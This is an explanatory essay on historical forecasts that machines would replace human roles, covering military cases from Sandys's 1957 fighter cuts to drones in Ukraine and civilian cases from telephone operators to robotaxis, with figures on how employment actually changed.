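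### What Sandys announced in 1957

In the Defence White Paper of April 1957, a statement of government policy, Britain's Minister of Defence, Duncan Sandys, wrote that a system of ground-to-air missiles "will, in due course, replace the manned aircraft of Fighter Command", the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that defended Britain itself. He thought the RAF was unlikely to need "fighter aircraft of types more advanced than the supersonic P1", which became the Lightning. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *The 1957 Defence White Paper Cancelled Projects* quotes both passages. Sandys is often remembered for declaring all manned aircraft obsolete, but these claims were narrower.

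Sandys was more cautious still when he presented the policy to the House of Commons. Airminded's *The H-bomber will always get through* records that he expected missiles to increasingly replace fighters, and ballistic rockets to replace the V-bombers, which carried Britain's nuclear weapons. But he said that "all that will not happen overnight" and that "a very wide variety of roles" would still need manned aircraft. In the air debate that May, the government said that British air forces in Germany, the Middle East and South-East Asia would keep relying on manned aircraft because of "the added flexibility that the human mind offers" (Hansard, 1957).

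Later writers also exaggerated the number of aircraft that Sandys cancelled. In a lecture summarised by the Royal Aeronautical Society, the aviation historian Tony Buttler lists three fighters that many publications wrongly say Sandys cancelled. Work on the Hawker P.1083 had ended in 1953, on the Supermarine 545 in 1955 and on the thin-wing Javelin in 1956. Airminded says Sandys also cancelled the Avro 720 rocket fighter, but Buttler dates its end to April 1955. Sandys did cancel the SR.177, a mixed jet and rocket fighter, and the search for a very advanced interceptor to follow it.

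### Ballistic missiles and the missions left over

The case for giving up on fighters began with the hydrogen bomb. The Strath Report, a secret official study from 1955, estimated that ten such bombs could cause 12 million casualties in Britain. If 100 bombers attacked and fighters shot down 90, an extraordinary success in any earlier war, ten would still get through. Ballistic missiles made the problem worse because in 1957 nobody could intercept one. Sandys concluded that Britain should spend its money on deterring an attack, and that the remaining fighters should protect the bomber bases instead of the whole country. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had also told him to save £100 million, so Sandys had a financial reason to favour the argument too.

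Sandys was right about ballistic missiles. Modern defences can shoot down some, but no country can stop a large nuclear attack. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, he told the Commons that recent developments had "strikingly confirmed" his policy (Hansard, 1957). His forecast about the V-bombers also largely came true for their main mission. The Royal Navy's Polaris submarines took over strategic nuclear deterrence in 1969, twelve years after the White Paper, although Sandys had expected land-based missiles to take over much of this role.

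For fighters, the outcome was stranger. In *Invented and Predicted Futures*, Jordan, a historian at King's College London, follows the number of squadrons:

| Date | RAF fighter squadrons |
|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 35 regular and 20 auxiliary |
| Sandys's plan for March 1959 | 20 |
| Decision of 1962 | 10, including several for bases abroad |
| End of 1969, in Britain | 7, including a training unit |
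| 1977, in Britain | 7, plus a training unit |

The first row is the sum of Sandys's cuts and the 20 squadrons he left. Few missiles arrived to replace the pilots. Six squadrons operated the improved version of the Bloodhound anti-aircraft missile at its peak in the late 1960s. Only two formed in Britain, and one of those moved to Cyprus in 1967. Ten years later, a single Bloodhound squadron was defending the United Kingdom. The government had cut its fighters to save money and because it thought defence was hopeless, and it never built the missile force that would have taken over their work.

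Sandys had considered too few of the ways the Soviet Union might attack. The Air Staff expected Soviet bombers to jam British radar and attack the radar stations, leaving missile crews without the information they needed. As officials realised that missiles could not cope with such an attack, Sandys modified his views. In 1958 one speaker in the House of Lords argued that the need for many manned bombers and fighters would continue "for an indefinite number of years" (Hansard, 1958). That December the government said its policy was unchanged.

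Britain also needed fighters for work that had little to do with a nuclear attack. The Air Ministry listed Cyprus, Aden, Singapore and Hong Kong as places that needed them, and Macmillan wanted to be able to intervene overseas. Fighters could fly to such places within days. They also police the airspace in peacetime. A pilot can fly alongside an unidentified aircraft, inspect it and escort it away, but a missile battery can only shoot it down or leave it alone. The RAF still sends up fighters to meet Russian long-range aircraft near Britain.

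In 1967 NATO gave up its plan to answer almost any Soviet attack with nuclear weapons and adopted "flexible response", which required stronger conventional defences. By 1977 the RAF had just under 100 fighters at home to face more than 200 Soviet bombers, and enough air-to-air missiles to last about three days. Fred Mulley, the defence secretary, called the defences "uncomfortably thin".

Sandys gave no date for his forecast about fighters beyond "in due course", so its timing cannot be judged, though the RAF still flies them almost seventy years later. He was partly right about the mechanism, since fighters could not protect Britain from nuclear missiles, but the country also needed them for other tasks.

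### One-third by 2010

In its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001, the US Congress set the armed forces two goals. One-third of the "operational deep strike force aircraft fleet", as *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007) quotes the act, was to be unmanned by 2010, and one-third of operational ground combat vehicles by 2015. Deep strike means attacking targets far behind the enemy's front line. The second goal covered only combat vehicles, but FedScoop later described it as covering 30 percent of all Army vehicles, which would include thousands of supply trucks.

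Congress was setting a goal rather than making a forecast, and the Senate committee behind it added $246.3 million to speed up the technology. Six years later, the same committee proposed requiring the Pentagon to certify that an unmanned system could not do the job before it developed a manned one, according to *senators love robots* (2006). This was a fair test of whether political support could remove the crews.

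In 2010, all American bombers and long-range strike jets still had crews. A 30 percent margin extends the deadline to 2013 for aircraft and to about 2020 for ground vehicles, but the forces still fell far short of making a third of either uncrewed, so both goals score "not yet".

Uncrewed aircraft did spread quickly, but for a different mission. After the attacks of September 2001, American forces spent most of the next decade fighting insurgents who had no air force and few anti-aircraft weapons. Commanders wanted aircraft that could watch a road or a house for many hours. *Thinking About the U.S. Military's Next Generation UAS Force* (2013) describes how the Pentagon therefore bought relatively cheap aircraft with cameras and other sensors for use in "permissive environments", where nobody was likely to shoot them down. By the Congressional Research Service's count, 31 percent of the Pentagon's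 aircraft were uncrewed by early 2012. That was close to the percentage in the law, but these aircraft could not do the job the law described. Most were Ravens, small scouts that a soldier launches by throwing.

Ground vehicles were technically harder to automate than aircraft. An aircraft at altitude meets few obstacles, but a ground vehicle has to distinguish a bush from a boulder. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert in 2004, partly to help meet the 2015 goal. The best entrant covered about seven miles of a 142-mile course. Five vehicles finished the next year's race, but the desert course had no traffic or enemies, which made it much simpler than a battlefield.

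Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan used thousands of small remote-controlled robots to disarm roadside bombs and scout dangerous places, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Pentagon's Robots*. The robots took over a few very dangerous tasks but did not replace combat vehicle crews. Shawn McKay, who led a study of automated Army vehicles at the research organisation RAND, said in 2020 that the technology still required human operators to watch the road and take control when the software could not cope. Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in FedScoop's article that such systems can also shift mental work rather than remove it, so that someone below the commander has to supervise every truck instead.

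### The people behind an uncrewed aircraft

The Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, are the best-known American uncrewed aircraft of this period. Two people fly each one from a ground station that may be in Nevada while the aircraft is over Asia. The pilot steers, and a sensor operator points the cameras and guides the weapons. A satellite link delays the signals by a second or more, which makes landing dangerous, so a separate crew near the airfield handles take-off and landing. Mechanics service the aircraft, technicians maintain the link, and intelligence analysts watch the video live. Because the aircraft stays up for most of a day, everyone except the landing crew works in shifts.

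In 2011 the Air Force told the *Los Angeles Times* that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, and about 300 for the larger Global Hawk. An F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 people per mission. General Philip Breedlove, then the service's second-ranking officer, said its biggest personnel problem was staffing its unmanned aircraft.

The Predator needed fewer people than an F-16 for each hour of watching, although critics of drones often quote these figures to argue that uncrewed aircraft save no labour. An F-16 mission lasts only a few hours. At four hours per mission, keeping one overhead all day would take six missions, with several aircraft and a much larger staff. Commanders responded to the Predator's saving in labour by asking for far more watching, and the number of round-the-clock patrols rose from a handful in the mid-2000s to about 60 in the early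 2010s. By 2017 the Air Force had more jobs for Predator and Reaper pilots than for the pilots of any other aircraft. These pilots no longer sat in the aircraft, and many found the shifts exhausting.

Removing the cockpit eliminates the cost of an ejection seat and oxygen supply, but the cost of displays and controls for the ground station typically cancels out that saving.

### The last strike fighter with a pilot

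In April 2015, US Navy Secretary Ray Mabus said the F-35 "should be, and almost certainly will be, the last manned strike ..." the Navy would ever buy or fly. Fox News' *navy secretary says future navy fighter planes will be unmanned* quotes him, but its headline makes a broader claim than he did. A strike fighter attacks targets on land or at sea as well as other aircraft. Navy Times' *SECNAV* (2015) explains that the Navy still expected people to fly the jets that fought other fighters.

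Mabus had some evidence. An experimental uncrewed jet, the X-47B, had already taken off from an aircraft carrier and landed on one, two of the hardest tasks in naval aviation. It began aerial refuelling tests on the day he spoke. The Navy planned to retire both X-47Bs after the tests, with about 85 percent of their flying life unused, because the uncrewed strike aircraft it wanted next would have a different design. In 2016 the Navy decided to make that next aircraft a tanker instead, to refuel crewed fighters and extend their range. The tanker would therefore complement the pilots Mabus had expected uncrewed aircraft to replace.

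On 29 September 2026 the Navy awarded Boeing a contract worth more than $20 billion to develop a new strike fighter, the F/A-XX. The acting Navy Secretary, Hung Cao, said that it would serve "the world's best aviators", according to *Department of War and U.S. Navy Award Boeing Contract for F/A-XX* (2026). Boeing is to deliver the aircraft from the 2030s, first to supplement the Navy's Super Hornets and later to replace them. The Pentagon had earlier tried to freeze the programme, according to Trevithick's *Boeing Wins F/A-XX Next Generation Navy Stealth Fighter Contract* (2026).

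Mabus gave no date, but he said "ever", so one new crewed strike fighter in service would prove him wrong. The Navy has paid for test aircraft but could still cancel the programme, so the forecast is not yet settled. His reasoning was partly right because uncrewed aircraft have improved as he expected.

They have even improved at the task he left to people. In a simulated dogfight that DARPA staged in 2020, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds. The simulation gave the program perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real pilot has. In 2023, AI software flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots aboard the modified plane.

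### Crewed fighters with uncrewed partners

The US Air Force now plans to use crewed and uncrewed aircraft together. Its next crewed fighter, the F-47, should first fly in 2028. The service wants at least 185 of them, the same number as the F-22s they will replace (Stassis, 2026, in *F-47 program producing test aircraft, on schedule for 2028 flight*). Both fighters have a single seat, so the replacement does not reduce the number of pilots.

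Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly themselves while a person directs what they do, will fly alongside them. The first two types went into production under contracts awarded in June 2026 (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). In September the Air Force said it intended to have at least 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, and *Vengeance and Fury* (Stassis, 2026) adds that they should perform many of the missions crewed fighters do today. This target is higher than those in the service's other recent plans. The Air Force also wants 500 new drones to succeed the Reaper (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). By early December one of the new jets had launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay in a test (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal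 bay*).

If the crewed fighter fleet stays near its present size of about 2,000, then 500 uncrewed jets would make up a fifth of the combined fleet in 2032. That is a smaller share than Congress wanted in the deep-strike fleet by 2010.

Planners keep a pilot near the uncrewed jets partly because an enemy could jam the radio link to a distant ground station and cut off an aircraft that needs instructions. A pilot a few miles away can use a shorter link that is harder to jam. Pentagon policy has also required commanders to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The jets may still need fewer people on the ground than the Predator did. The Air Force says it will keep many of them ready without flying them every day, because software does not need practice, and it expects to need substantially fewer airmen to support them.

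How this will affect the number of pilots is less clear. Suppose one pilot with two uncrewed partners could do the work of three of today's fighters. An air force could then fly the same missions with a third of the pilots, or keep all its pilots and triple its strength. It will be tempted to keep them all if it expects a rival to do the same. A car maker that can meet its orders with fewer workers has no such reason to keep the rest.

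### How horse cavalry disappeared

Armies have given up some roles completely. In 1900, every major army had large horse cavalry forces, and by the mid-1950s almost none did. The rifle and the machine gun started the decline, but armies finished replacing horse cavalry only when they had enough motor vehicles.

Cavalry charged the enemy, scouted, pursued beaten armies and moved riflemen quickly to where a commander needed them. By the Boer War of 1899–1902, rapid rifle fire had made the charge extremely dangerous. Erskine Childers, a writer who had served in that war, argued in *War and the Arme Blanche* (1910) that the sword and lance were out of date and that mounted soldiers should fight with rifles. Douglas Haig, who later commanded the British army in France, had written in 1907 that cavalry's role on the battlefield would keep growing.

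Childers was right about weapons. Machine guns and barbed wire made cavalry charges rare in France during the First World War, but they could not replace cavalry for scouting or pursuit. Aircraft took over much of the scouting during the war, but mounted troops were still useful in open country such as Palestine, where the Australian Light Horse captured Beersheba with a charge in 1917. Armoured cars, lorries and tanks took on the remaining tasks as they became reliable enough to travel long distances.

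The British army took the horses from its first two cavalry regiments in 1928 and from its last during the Second World War. American cavalrymen made their last mounted charge in the Philippines in January 1942, and Congress abolished the cavalry as a separate branch in 1950. The Soviet Union, which had bad roads, plenty of horses and too few lorries, used cavalry throughout the war and disbanded its last cavalry divisions in the 1950s. A forecaster who declared the cavalry obsolete in 1902 because of the rifle would have been right that the role would disappear, but about forty years early and only partly right about the reason.

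Many cavalrymen kept their jobs by changing what they did. Whole regiments moved from horses to armoured vehicles, and several still call themselves cavalry. The army needed experienced soldiers and could order them to retrain, which few civilian employers can do.

### The tank and the infantryman

Infantry have outlasted several weapons that some people thought would replace them. After the First World War, the British officer J. F. C. Fuller argued that tanks would decide battles and leave infantry with secondary duties, such as guarding captured ground. Tanks became central to the Second World War, but those that advanced without infantry were easy targets for hidden anti-tank guns, so armies learned to send tanks and infantry together.

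Many observers later used the same kind of argument to conclude that the tank was obsolete, after Egyptian infantry with guided missiles and rocket launchers destroyed large numbers of Israeli tanks in the first days of the Yom Kippur War in October 1973. The Israelis had sent tanks forward with too little infantry and artillery. Once they used all three together, they could force the missile operators to take cover, and missiles of that period missed if their operators stopped steering them. In the following decade, engineers developed new kinds of armour against the missiles' warheads.

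In November 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, told a parliamentary committee that the old idea of big tank battles on the European land mass was over. Three months later Russia invaded Ukraine with thousands of armoured vehicles. Oryx, a group that counts losses from photographs and videos, had confirmed the loss of more than 4,000 Russian tanks by the end of 2025. These losses show how vulnerable tanks had become, but also that commanders on both sides kept using them. By 2024 drones had made approaching the front so dangerous that crews often hid their tanks and fired from a distance. Other crews welded cages and sheds of scrap metal over their tanks.

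Starting in 2020, the US Marine Corps disposed of all its tanks, and its tank crews lost their role, because its mission had changed. It was preparing to fight from small islands in the Pacific and thought the Army could supply tanks if the Marines needed them.

### Drones in Ukraine

The main weapon of the later war in Ukraine was the first-person-view drone, a small aircraft costing a few hundred dollars. Its operator watches its camera feed through goggles and flies it into a vehicle, a trench or a single soldier. In March 2025 Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, told *The New York Times* that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said drones accounted for more than 80 percent of the enemy targets Ukraine destroyed.

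These shares are probably somewhat too high. A drone films its own attack, while an artillery crew often can't see what its shell did. Ukraine also rewarded units with equipment for hits they could prove on video, and drones finished off many vehicles that mines or artillery had already stopped. But even if the true share was only half, that would be a large change from 2022, when artillery did most of the killing.

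Each side worked hard to make the other's drones fail. The simplest method was to jam the radio link between the drone and its operator. In 2023 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, mostly to electronic warfare. When operators changed frequencies, the other side jammed the new ones. Russian units then began to use large numbers of drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable that trails behind them for ten kilometres or more. Radio jammers cannot affect these drones, but the cable can snag and limits their range. To stop attacking drones, soldiers hung nets over supply roads, carried shotguns and sent up other drones to ram them. Russia also set up a special force to find and kill Ukrainian drone crews.

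In early 2025 RUSI researchers reported that between 60 and 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the place and the operators' skill. The difference matters for the number of people needed. Suppose a crew flies ten drones a day and a commander wants 100 to reach their targets:

| Drones that fail | Drones that arrive per crew | Crews needed |
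|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 25 |
| 80% | 2 | 50 |

Better jamming would double the number of crews needed, even if the drones stayed the same. A crew often included a pilot, a second person who watched the area through another drone, and a technician who prepared the explosives, so 50 crews might mean 150 people, not counting the people who built and repaired the drones. In 2024 Ukraine made its drone units a separate branch of the armed forces.

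Ground robots also began to do some of the infantry's work. By 2025 Ukrainian brigades used small tracked and wheeled vehicles to bring up ammunition and water, lay mines and carry back the wounded, because drones were likely to attack any truck near the front. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi using only ground robots and drones. The next summer another brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines without any Ukrainian infantry present. People steered nearly all of these vehicles remotely, and many were stopped by mud, craters or lost radio signals.

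Despite these machines, Ukraine never had enough infantry. It lowered the minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 in April 2024. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. In many places two or three people held a position for weeks, with hundreds of metres between positions, and small Russian groups walked through the gaps. Drones could kill many of these attackers but could not search every cellar or stay in a ruined village to keep the enemy out.

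Drones replaced some infantry by letting far fewer soldiers hold the same ground, but they also made the job so dangerous that fewer people were willing to do it. Heavy losses, exhaustion and the unpopularity of conscription would have caused a shortage of infantry anyway. Unfilled infantry posts therefore don't show that drones had failed to do infantry work.

### When someone is trying to make the machine fail

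A program that reliably recognises tumours will usually go on doing so until the scanners or the patients change, because tumours do not change their appearance in response to new software. A military machine may work well for six months and then fail because the enemy has captured one and taken it apart. In terms of the headcount identity, an employer who buys a machine expects the human hours per unit of output to fall and stay down, but in war the enemy is trying to push them up again.

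How much output an army needs also depends on what its opponent has, whereas demand for cloth slows once people have enough of it. If both sides double the number of drones each operator can control, neither gains an advantage, and neither can safely dismiss half its operators. Two governments could agree to cut their forces together, but they would have to trust each other or find a way to verify the cuts.

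Some civilian workers, such as fraud investigators and computer security staff, also face opponents who study their software and look for ways around it, so forecasts about those jobs have the same weakness as military ones. Most translators and factory workers have no such opponents, so the survival of the pilot's role is only weak evidence that they will keep their jobs.

An enemy's adaptation doesn't always preserve human work. Jamming at first requires more operators because more drones fail, but it also gives engineers a strong reason to build drones that need no operator at the end of the flight. By 2025 both sides in Ukraine were using some that could lock on to a target and steer themselves for the last few hundred metres. Attacks on drone crews also encourage armies to move the crews farther back or do without them. Cavalry officers tried many ways to keep the horse useful, including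 fighting on foot with rifles. But armies on both sides could move troops faster in lorries, and keeping horses gave an army no advantage over one that had replaced them.

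## Roles that did disappear, and roles wrongly called safe

Machines have ended some civilian roles as completely as lorries and tanks ended the horse cavalry, and have greatly reduced others that forecasters thought fairly safe. Collections of failed forecasts leave out both kinds of case, so they make the record look more reassuring than it is.

### The 1950 census count

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) checked what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. Only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, another 32 disappeared because demand for them fell, such as boarding-house keeping, and five because their technology became obsolete, such as telegraphy.

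The count is a narrow test, though people often cite it as evidence that machines almost never end a role. A forecast that newer technology would put telegraph operators out of work would have been right, even though no machine took over their work at the telegraph key. When judging forecasts, those five occupations should therefore be counted alongside elevator operators.

The count also leaves out any decline that stops short of zero. The Census Bureau counted about 4.3 million farmers in 1950 and 1.3 million in 1970, yet farming still counts as a surviving occupation. Tractors and other machines played a large part in that 70 percent fall. Large declines are uncommon but do happen. In Bureau of Labor Statistics data for 1999 to 2018, 21 of 669 occupations shrank by half or more per decade.

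Some roles were too small to have their own census category. The census grouped aeroplane navigators with pilots, so the navigators could all lose their jobs without the category disappearing. *US Labor Market Experiencing Unprecedented Calm* (2017), from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, counted jobs instead of job titles. It concluded that technology had not directly created more jobs than it eliminated in any decade since 1850, though total employment grew strongly for most of that time.

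### Telephone operators

In the early 1920s AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, was the country's largest employer. About half its workers were operators, nearly all of them young women. When a caller picked up the phone, a light came on at a switchboard. An operator asked for the number and plugged a cable into the right socket, or passed the call to a colleague who could reach the line. At busy times, the operator who answered might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour, and the colleague who completed the connection might handle 800 to 1,000.

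Telephone operators' work became harder as the network grew. A network with *N* subscribers has *N*(*N* − 1) ÷ 2 possible connections, so a city with 45,000 telephones had about a billion. Large cities needed more operators per call, and each operator had to learn more exchanges.

Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. The story goes that the local operator was married to a rival undertaker and sent Strowger's callers to her husband. In the system later developed from it, dialling a 3 sent three electrical pulses to the exchange. The pulses raised a metal arm to the third of ten levels, and the arm then swept round until it reached a free line to the next switch. The next digit moved another arm in the same way. The last switch used two digits, one to raise its arm and one to turn it, to select one of a hundred telephones.

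The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, but AT&T did not install its own dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It finished the changeover on Santa Catalina Island, California, in June 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why automation took almost ninety years. For the first thirty years, the machines were not good enough. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s found no real savings or improvement in service, and automatic switching did not match operators in speed and accuracy until about 1917.

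After that the main obstacle was deployment. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories, bills and prices around operators, and had to change them all. Callers in big cities, for instance, asked for an exchange by name, which they could not dial until someone thought of printing letters beside the ten numbers. The company also had to teach its customers to dial and get regulators to approve new prices. Because the machines saved the most money where the network was most complicated, they paid for themselves in big cities decades before they did in small towns.

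AT&T's engineers made the most accurate forecast. In 1917 they expected dial service to reduce the need for operators in large cities by 70 to 80 percent. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) found that when a smaller city switched to dial, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working there as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

The public argument was less careful. Press's *Yesterday's Futures of Work* recounts that AT&T told customers who disliked dialling that it would soon need more operators than there were suitable young women. A union organiser testified in 1940 that the dial system was wasteful, clumsy and "anti-social". Congressional hearings at about that time raised the fear that "in a few years" the service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized". It was eventually mechanized, but this took another 38 years.

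For decades, the national number of telephone operators made the prediction look wrong. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020), an earlier version of the same study, puts the share of Bell telephones with dial service at 32 percent in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940. Yet the Census Bureau counted about 190,000 operators in 1920, 249,000 in 1930, 214,000 in 1940, 375,000 in 1950 and 420,000 in 1970. The machines at first handled only local calls. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and hotels, hospitals and large firms hired their own for private switchboards. Americans made so many more calls that the remaining work employed more people than the whole job had in 1920. The total collapsed only after callers could dial long-distance numbers themselves and computers took over much of the rest. By the early 2020s, telephone companies and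 similar employers had roughly 5,000 operators.

### What happened to the operators

Feigenbaum and Gross compared 2,846 cities, 261 of which had switched to dial by 1940. Because women often changed their names when they married, Feigenbaum and Gross tracked them using family trees that amateur genealogists had linked to census records. They then compared operators with working women of the same age, background and neighbourhood, and with operators in cities that still used switchboards.

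Ten years later, operators in the cities that had switched were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Older women in particular left the workforce. AT&T's internal memos describe turnover of up to 40 percent a year, so many operators would have quit anyway, but the job was one of the few that offered young women a possible career.

The high turnover also meant that many women worked as operators at some point. To keep 100 operators at that rate, a company had to hire 40 a year, or 400 in a decade. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that automation may have closed off a first job for as much as 10 to 15 percent of the generations most affected. Yet young women who came of age after the switch were as likely to have jobs as those who came of age before it. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, or worked in restaurants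 for somewhat less. Other jobs seem not to have made up for the loss in cities dominated by manufacturing and in places hit hard by the Depression, where employers had less need for these women. Wage data for the period are also limited, so researchers could have missed a modest fall in pay.

Conversable Economist's *Telephone Operators* (2024) reaches the usual economist's conclusion that the ultimate answer to such disruption is growth in other jobs, with a case for unemployment insurance and retraining in the meantime. That answer suits the young women who had yet to start work much better than it suits a 35-year-old operator. English bootmaking had shrunk slowly enough to spare most working bootmakers, but a telephone exchange could switch to dial in a few minutes.

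### Elevator operators, human computers and flight crews

An elevator operator started and stopped the car, lined it up with the floor and worked the doors. Automatic elevators existed by about 1900, and small apartment buildings could use simple push-button ones. Tall office buildings needed more, including doors that would not crush anyone and controls that could send several cars where people were waiting. Passengers also disliked riding without an operator. In September 1945 some 15,000 elevator operators and other building workers went on strike in New York and kept much of the city from its offices, which gave owners a strong reason to do without operators. Reliable systems for large buildings arrived around 1950, and the role all but disappeared over the next two or three decades. All five conditions held. Coverage was easy because passengers could press the button themselves, and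 new buildings created no jobs for operators because their elevators didn't need them. The role took about seventy years to disappear after the first automatic elevators, mostly because of delays in deployment and passengers' distrust.

Until the 1940s a "computer" was usually a person, often a woman with a mathematics degree, who did calculations for an observatory, an aircraft laboratory or the army. With a desk calculator, one person needed about 20 hours to work out the path of a shell that flew for a minute. ENIAC, which the US Army unveiled in 1946, did it in about 30 seconds. Electronic computers could do the whole job almost from the start, and organizations adopted them as they became cheaper and more reliable. Human computers were still checking results for NASA in the early 1960s, but the role had disappeared by about 1970. Six of the army's human computers became ENIAC's first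 programmers, and others learned to program at NASA.

Long-distance airliners of the 1950s often carried a navigator, who fixed the aircraft's position from the stars and radio signals, and a flight engineer, who watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's accelerations since take-off, removed most of the need for navigators. The Boeing 747 entered service with it in 1970, and by the mid-1970s most airlines had stopped carrying navigators.

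Flight engineers lasted longer because of a dispute over safety. Pilots' unions wanted three people in the cockpit, while manufacturers argued that automatic monitoring made two enough. In 1981 a presidential task force sided with the manufacturers, and the Boeing 767 entered service the next year with two pilots and no engineer's seat. Pilots took over the engineer's remaining tasks. Airlines kept their older jets for another twenty years or so, and the role shrank gradually as those jets wore out. Air travel grew enormously in those decades, but new aircraft added no jobs for engineers, so rising demand for flights did not increase demand for the role.

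### Declines that forecasters underestimated

Forecasters can also be wrong by being too calm. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compared its own projections for 2008–18 with what happened. Its large misses included these:

| Occupation | Jobs in 2008 | Projected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 341,600 | −11% | −51% |
| Computer programmers | 426,700 | −3% | −41% |
| Journalists and news analysts | 69,300 | −6% | −28% |
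| Reservation and ticket agents | 168,300 | +8% | −21% |

Travel websites let customers do much of the ticket agents' work themselves, which the Bureau might have expected in 2008. Journalists lost their jobs mainly because readers and advertisers left for the internet, which removed the income that paid for the journalists' work and left that work undone.

The Bureau attributes the decline in telemarketers mostly to do-not-call registers and caller ID. These helped customers avoid sales calls, which reduced the number of workers without any machine making the calls. However, the national do-not-call register had opened in 2003, so the forecasters already knew about it. Offshoring is unlikely to be the main reason, because companies also sent customer service work abroad and American jobs in that occupation still grew by 32 percent. Reclassification is harder to rule out. Call centres often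 combine selling with service, and customer service jobs were about 321,000 above their projection while telemarketing jobs were 136,000 below theirs. Some of the missing telemarketers may have been doing similar work under another title, but the totals can't show how many.

The case for reclassification is much stronger for programmers. Employers increasingly advertised for "software developers", who also design programs, and the Bureau counts them separately. Its occupational handbooks give figures for both groups:

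| | 2008 | Projected for 2018 | Actual in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 426,700 | 414,400 | 250,300 |
| Software developers | 909,600 | 1,204,800 | 1,365,500 |
| Both | 1,336,300 | 1,619,200 | 1,615,800 |

The projection for programmers and developers combined was almost exactly right. The country had 164,000 fewer programmers than the Bureau expected and 161,000 more developers. The Bureau attributes the further decline in programmers it expected after 2019 mostly to offshoring, which probably removed some of the simpler coding earlier as well. But if offshoring had been the main cause of the miss, the combined total should also have fallen short, unless demand for developers happened to beat expectations by nearly the same amount. Programmers who could only turn someone else's design into code were in a shrinking occupation that decade, with almost no warning in the official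 forecast, while those who could also design software probably faced little risk.

### Driving: wrong in both directions

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that would be very hard to computerize. A truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to judge the speed of other cars, notice a child on the pavement and guess what each will do next. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that could reproduce what the driver does.

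In 2004 the evidence seemed to support Levy and Murnane's view that driving was safe from automation, since the best entrant in the Pentagon's desert race that year managed about seven miles. But by October 2010 Google's experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with a person ready to take over, and in 2020 its sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write down the rules for driving. Engineers instead used detailed maps, laser sensors and software that learned from examples. The left turn was a good example of a hard task, as Waymo's cars still had trouble with it in 2018, but that difficulty was a poor reason to call the role safe.

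By the mid-2010s many forecasters had taken the opposite view. In 2016 Lyft's president, John Zimmer, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of the ride-hailing company's rides within five years. Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota in 2021. Even allowing 30 percent more time, the deadline passed in early 2023 with people still driving nearly all of Lyft's cars, so the forecast counts as "not yet". In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, estimated that driverless trucks could reduce the need for truck drivers in the United States and Europe by 50 to 70 percent by 2030. That could still happen, but the need for drivers would now have to fall very suddenly.

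In February 2026 Waymo's robotaxis were giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and Baidu had reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in China the previous autumn. If a full-time driver gives two rides an hour for 40 hours a week, Waymo was doing the work of about 5,000 drivers. That is very few compared with the country's hundreds of thousands of ride-hailing drivers, but the effect on a single city can be large. The data firm YipitData estimated that Waymo had about a quarter of the ride-hailing market in its San Francisco service area by the spring of 2025. The cars need little human help. Waymo said it had about 70 people on duty at a time to give guidance to some 3,000 vehicles in ambiguous situations, or one person for every 43 cars, though other workers clean, charge and repair them.

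Driverless trucks are further behind. The American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in the spring of 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the front seat at the truck maker's request. Early in 2026, Aurora expected to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. If each did the work of three drivers, 200 trucks would replace 600 drivers. The United States had about 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers in 2024, up from 1.8 million in 2008.

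A long motorway route is easier to automate than a city street, but truck drivers also inspect the truck, secure the load and deal with breakdowns. The Bureau of Labor Statistics points out that some estimates of the jobs at risk used a group of three million that includes delivery and sales drivers. It adds that even heavy-truck drivers include people who drive cement mixers and never do long-haul routes. Driverless trucks could eliminate many long-haul jobs while leaving most of these other jobs in place.

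### What the vanished roles had in common

Elevator operators, human computers, navigators and flight engineers each had a narrow role with one dominant task, and they worked in controlled settings. An elevator moves in a shaft, a telephone call follows a wire, and a calculation involves only numbers. A taxi driver's role is also narrow, but the street is full of people who don't follow instructions, which largely explains why driving took so much longer to automate than engineers hoped.

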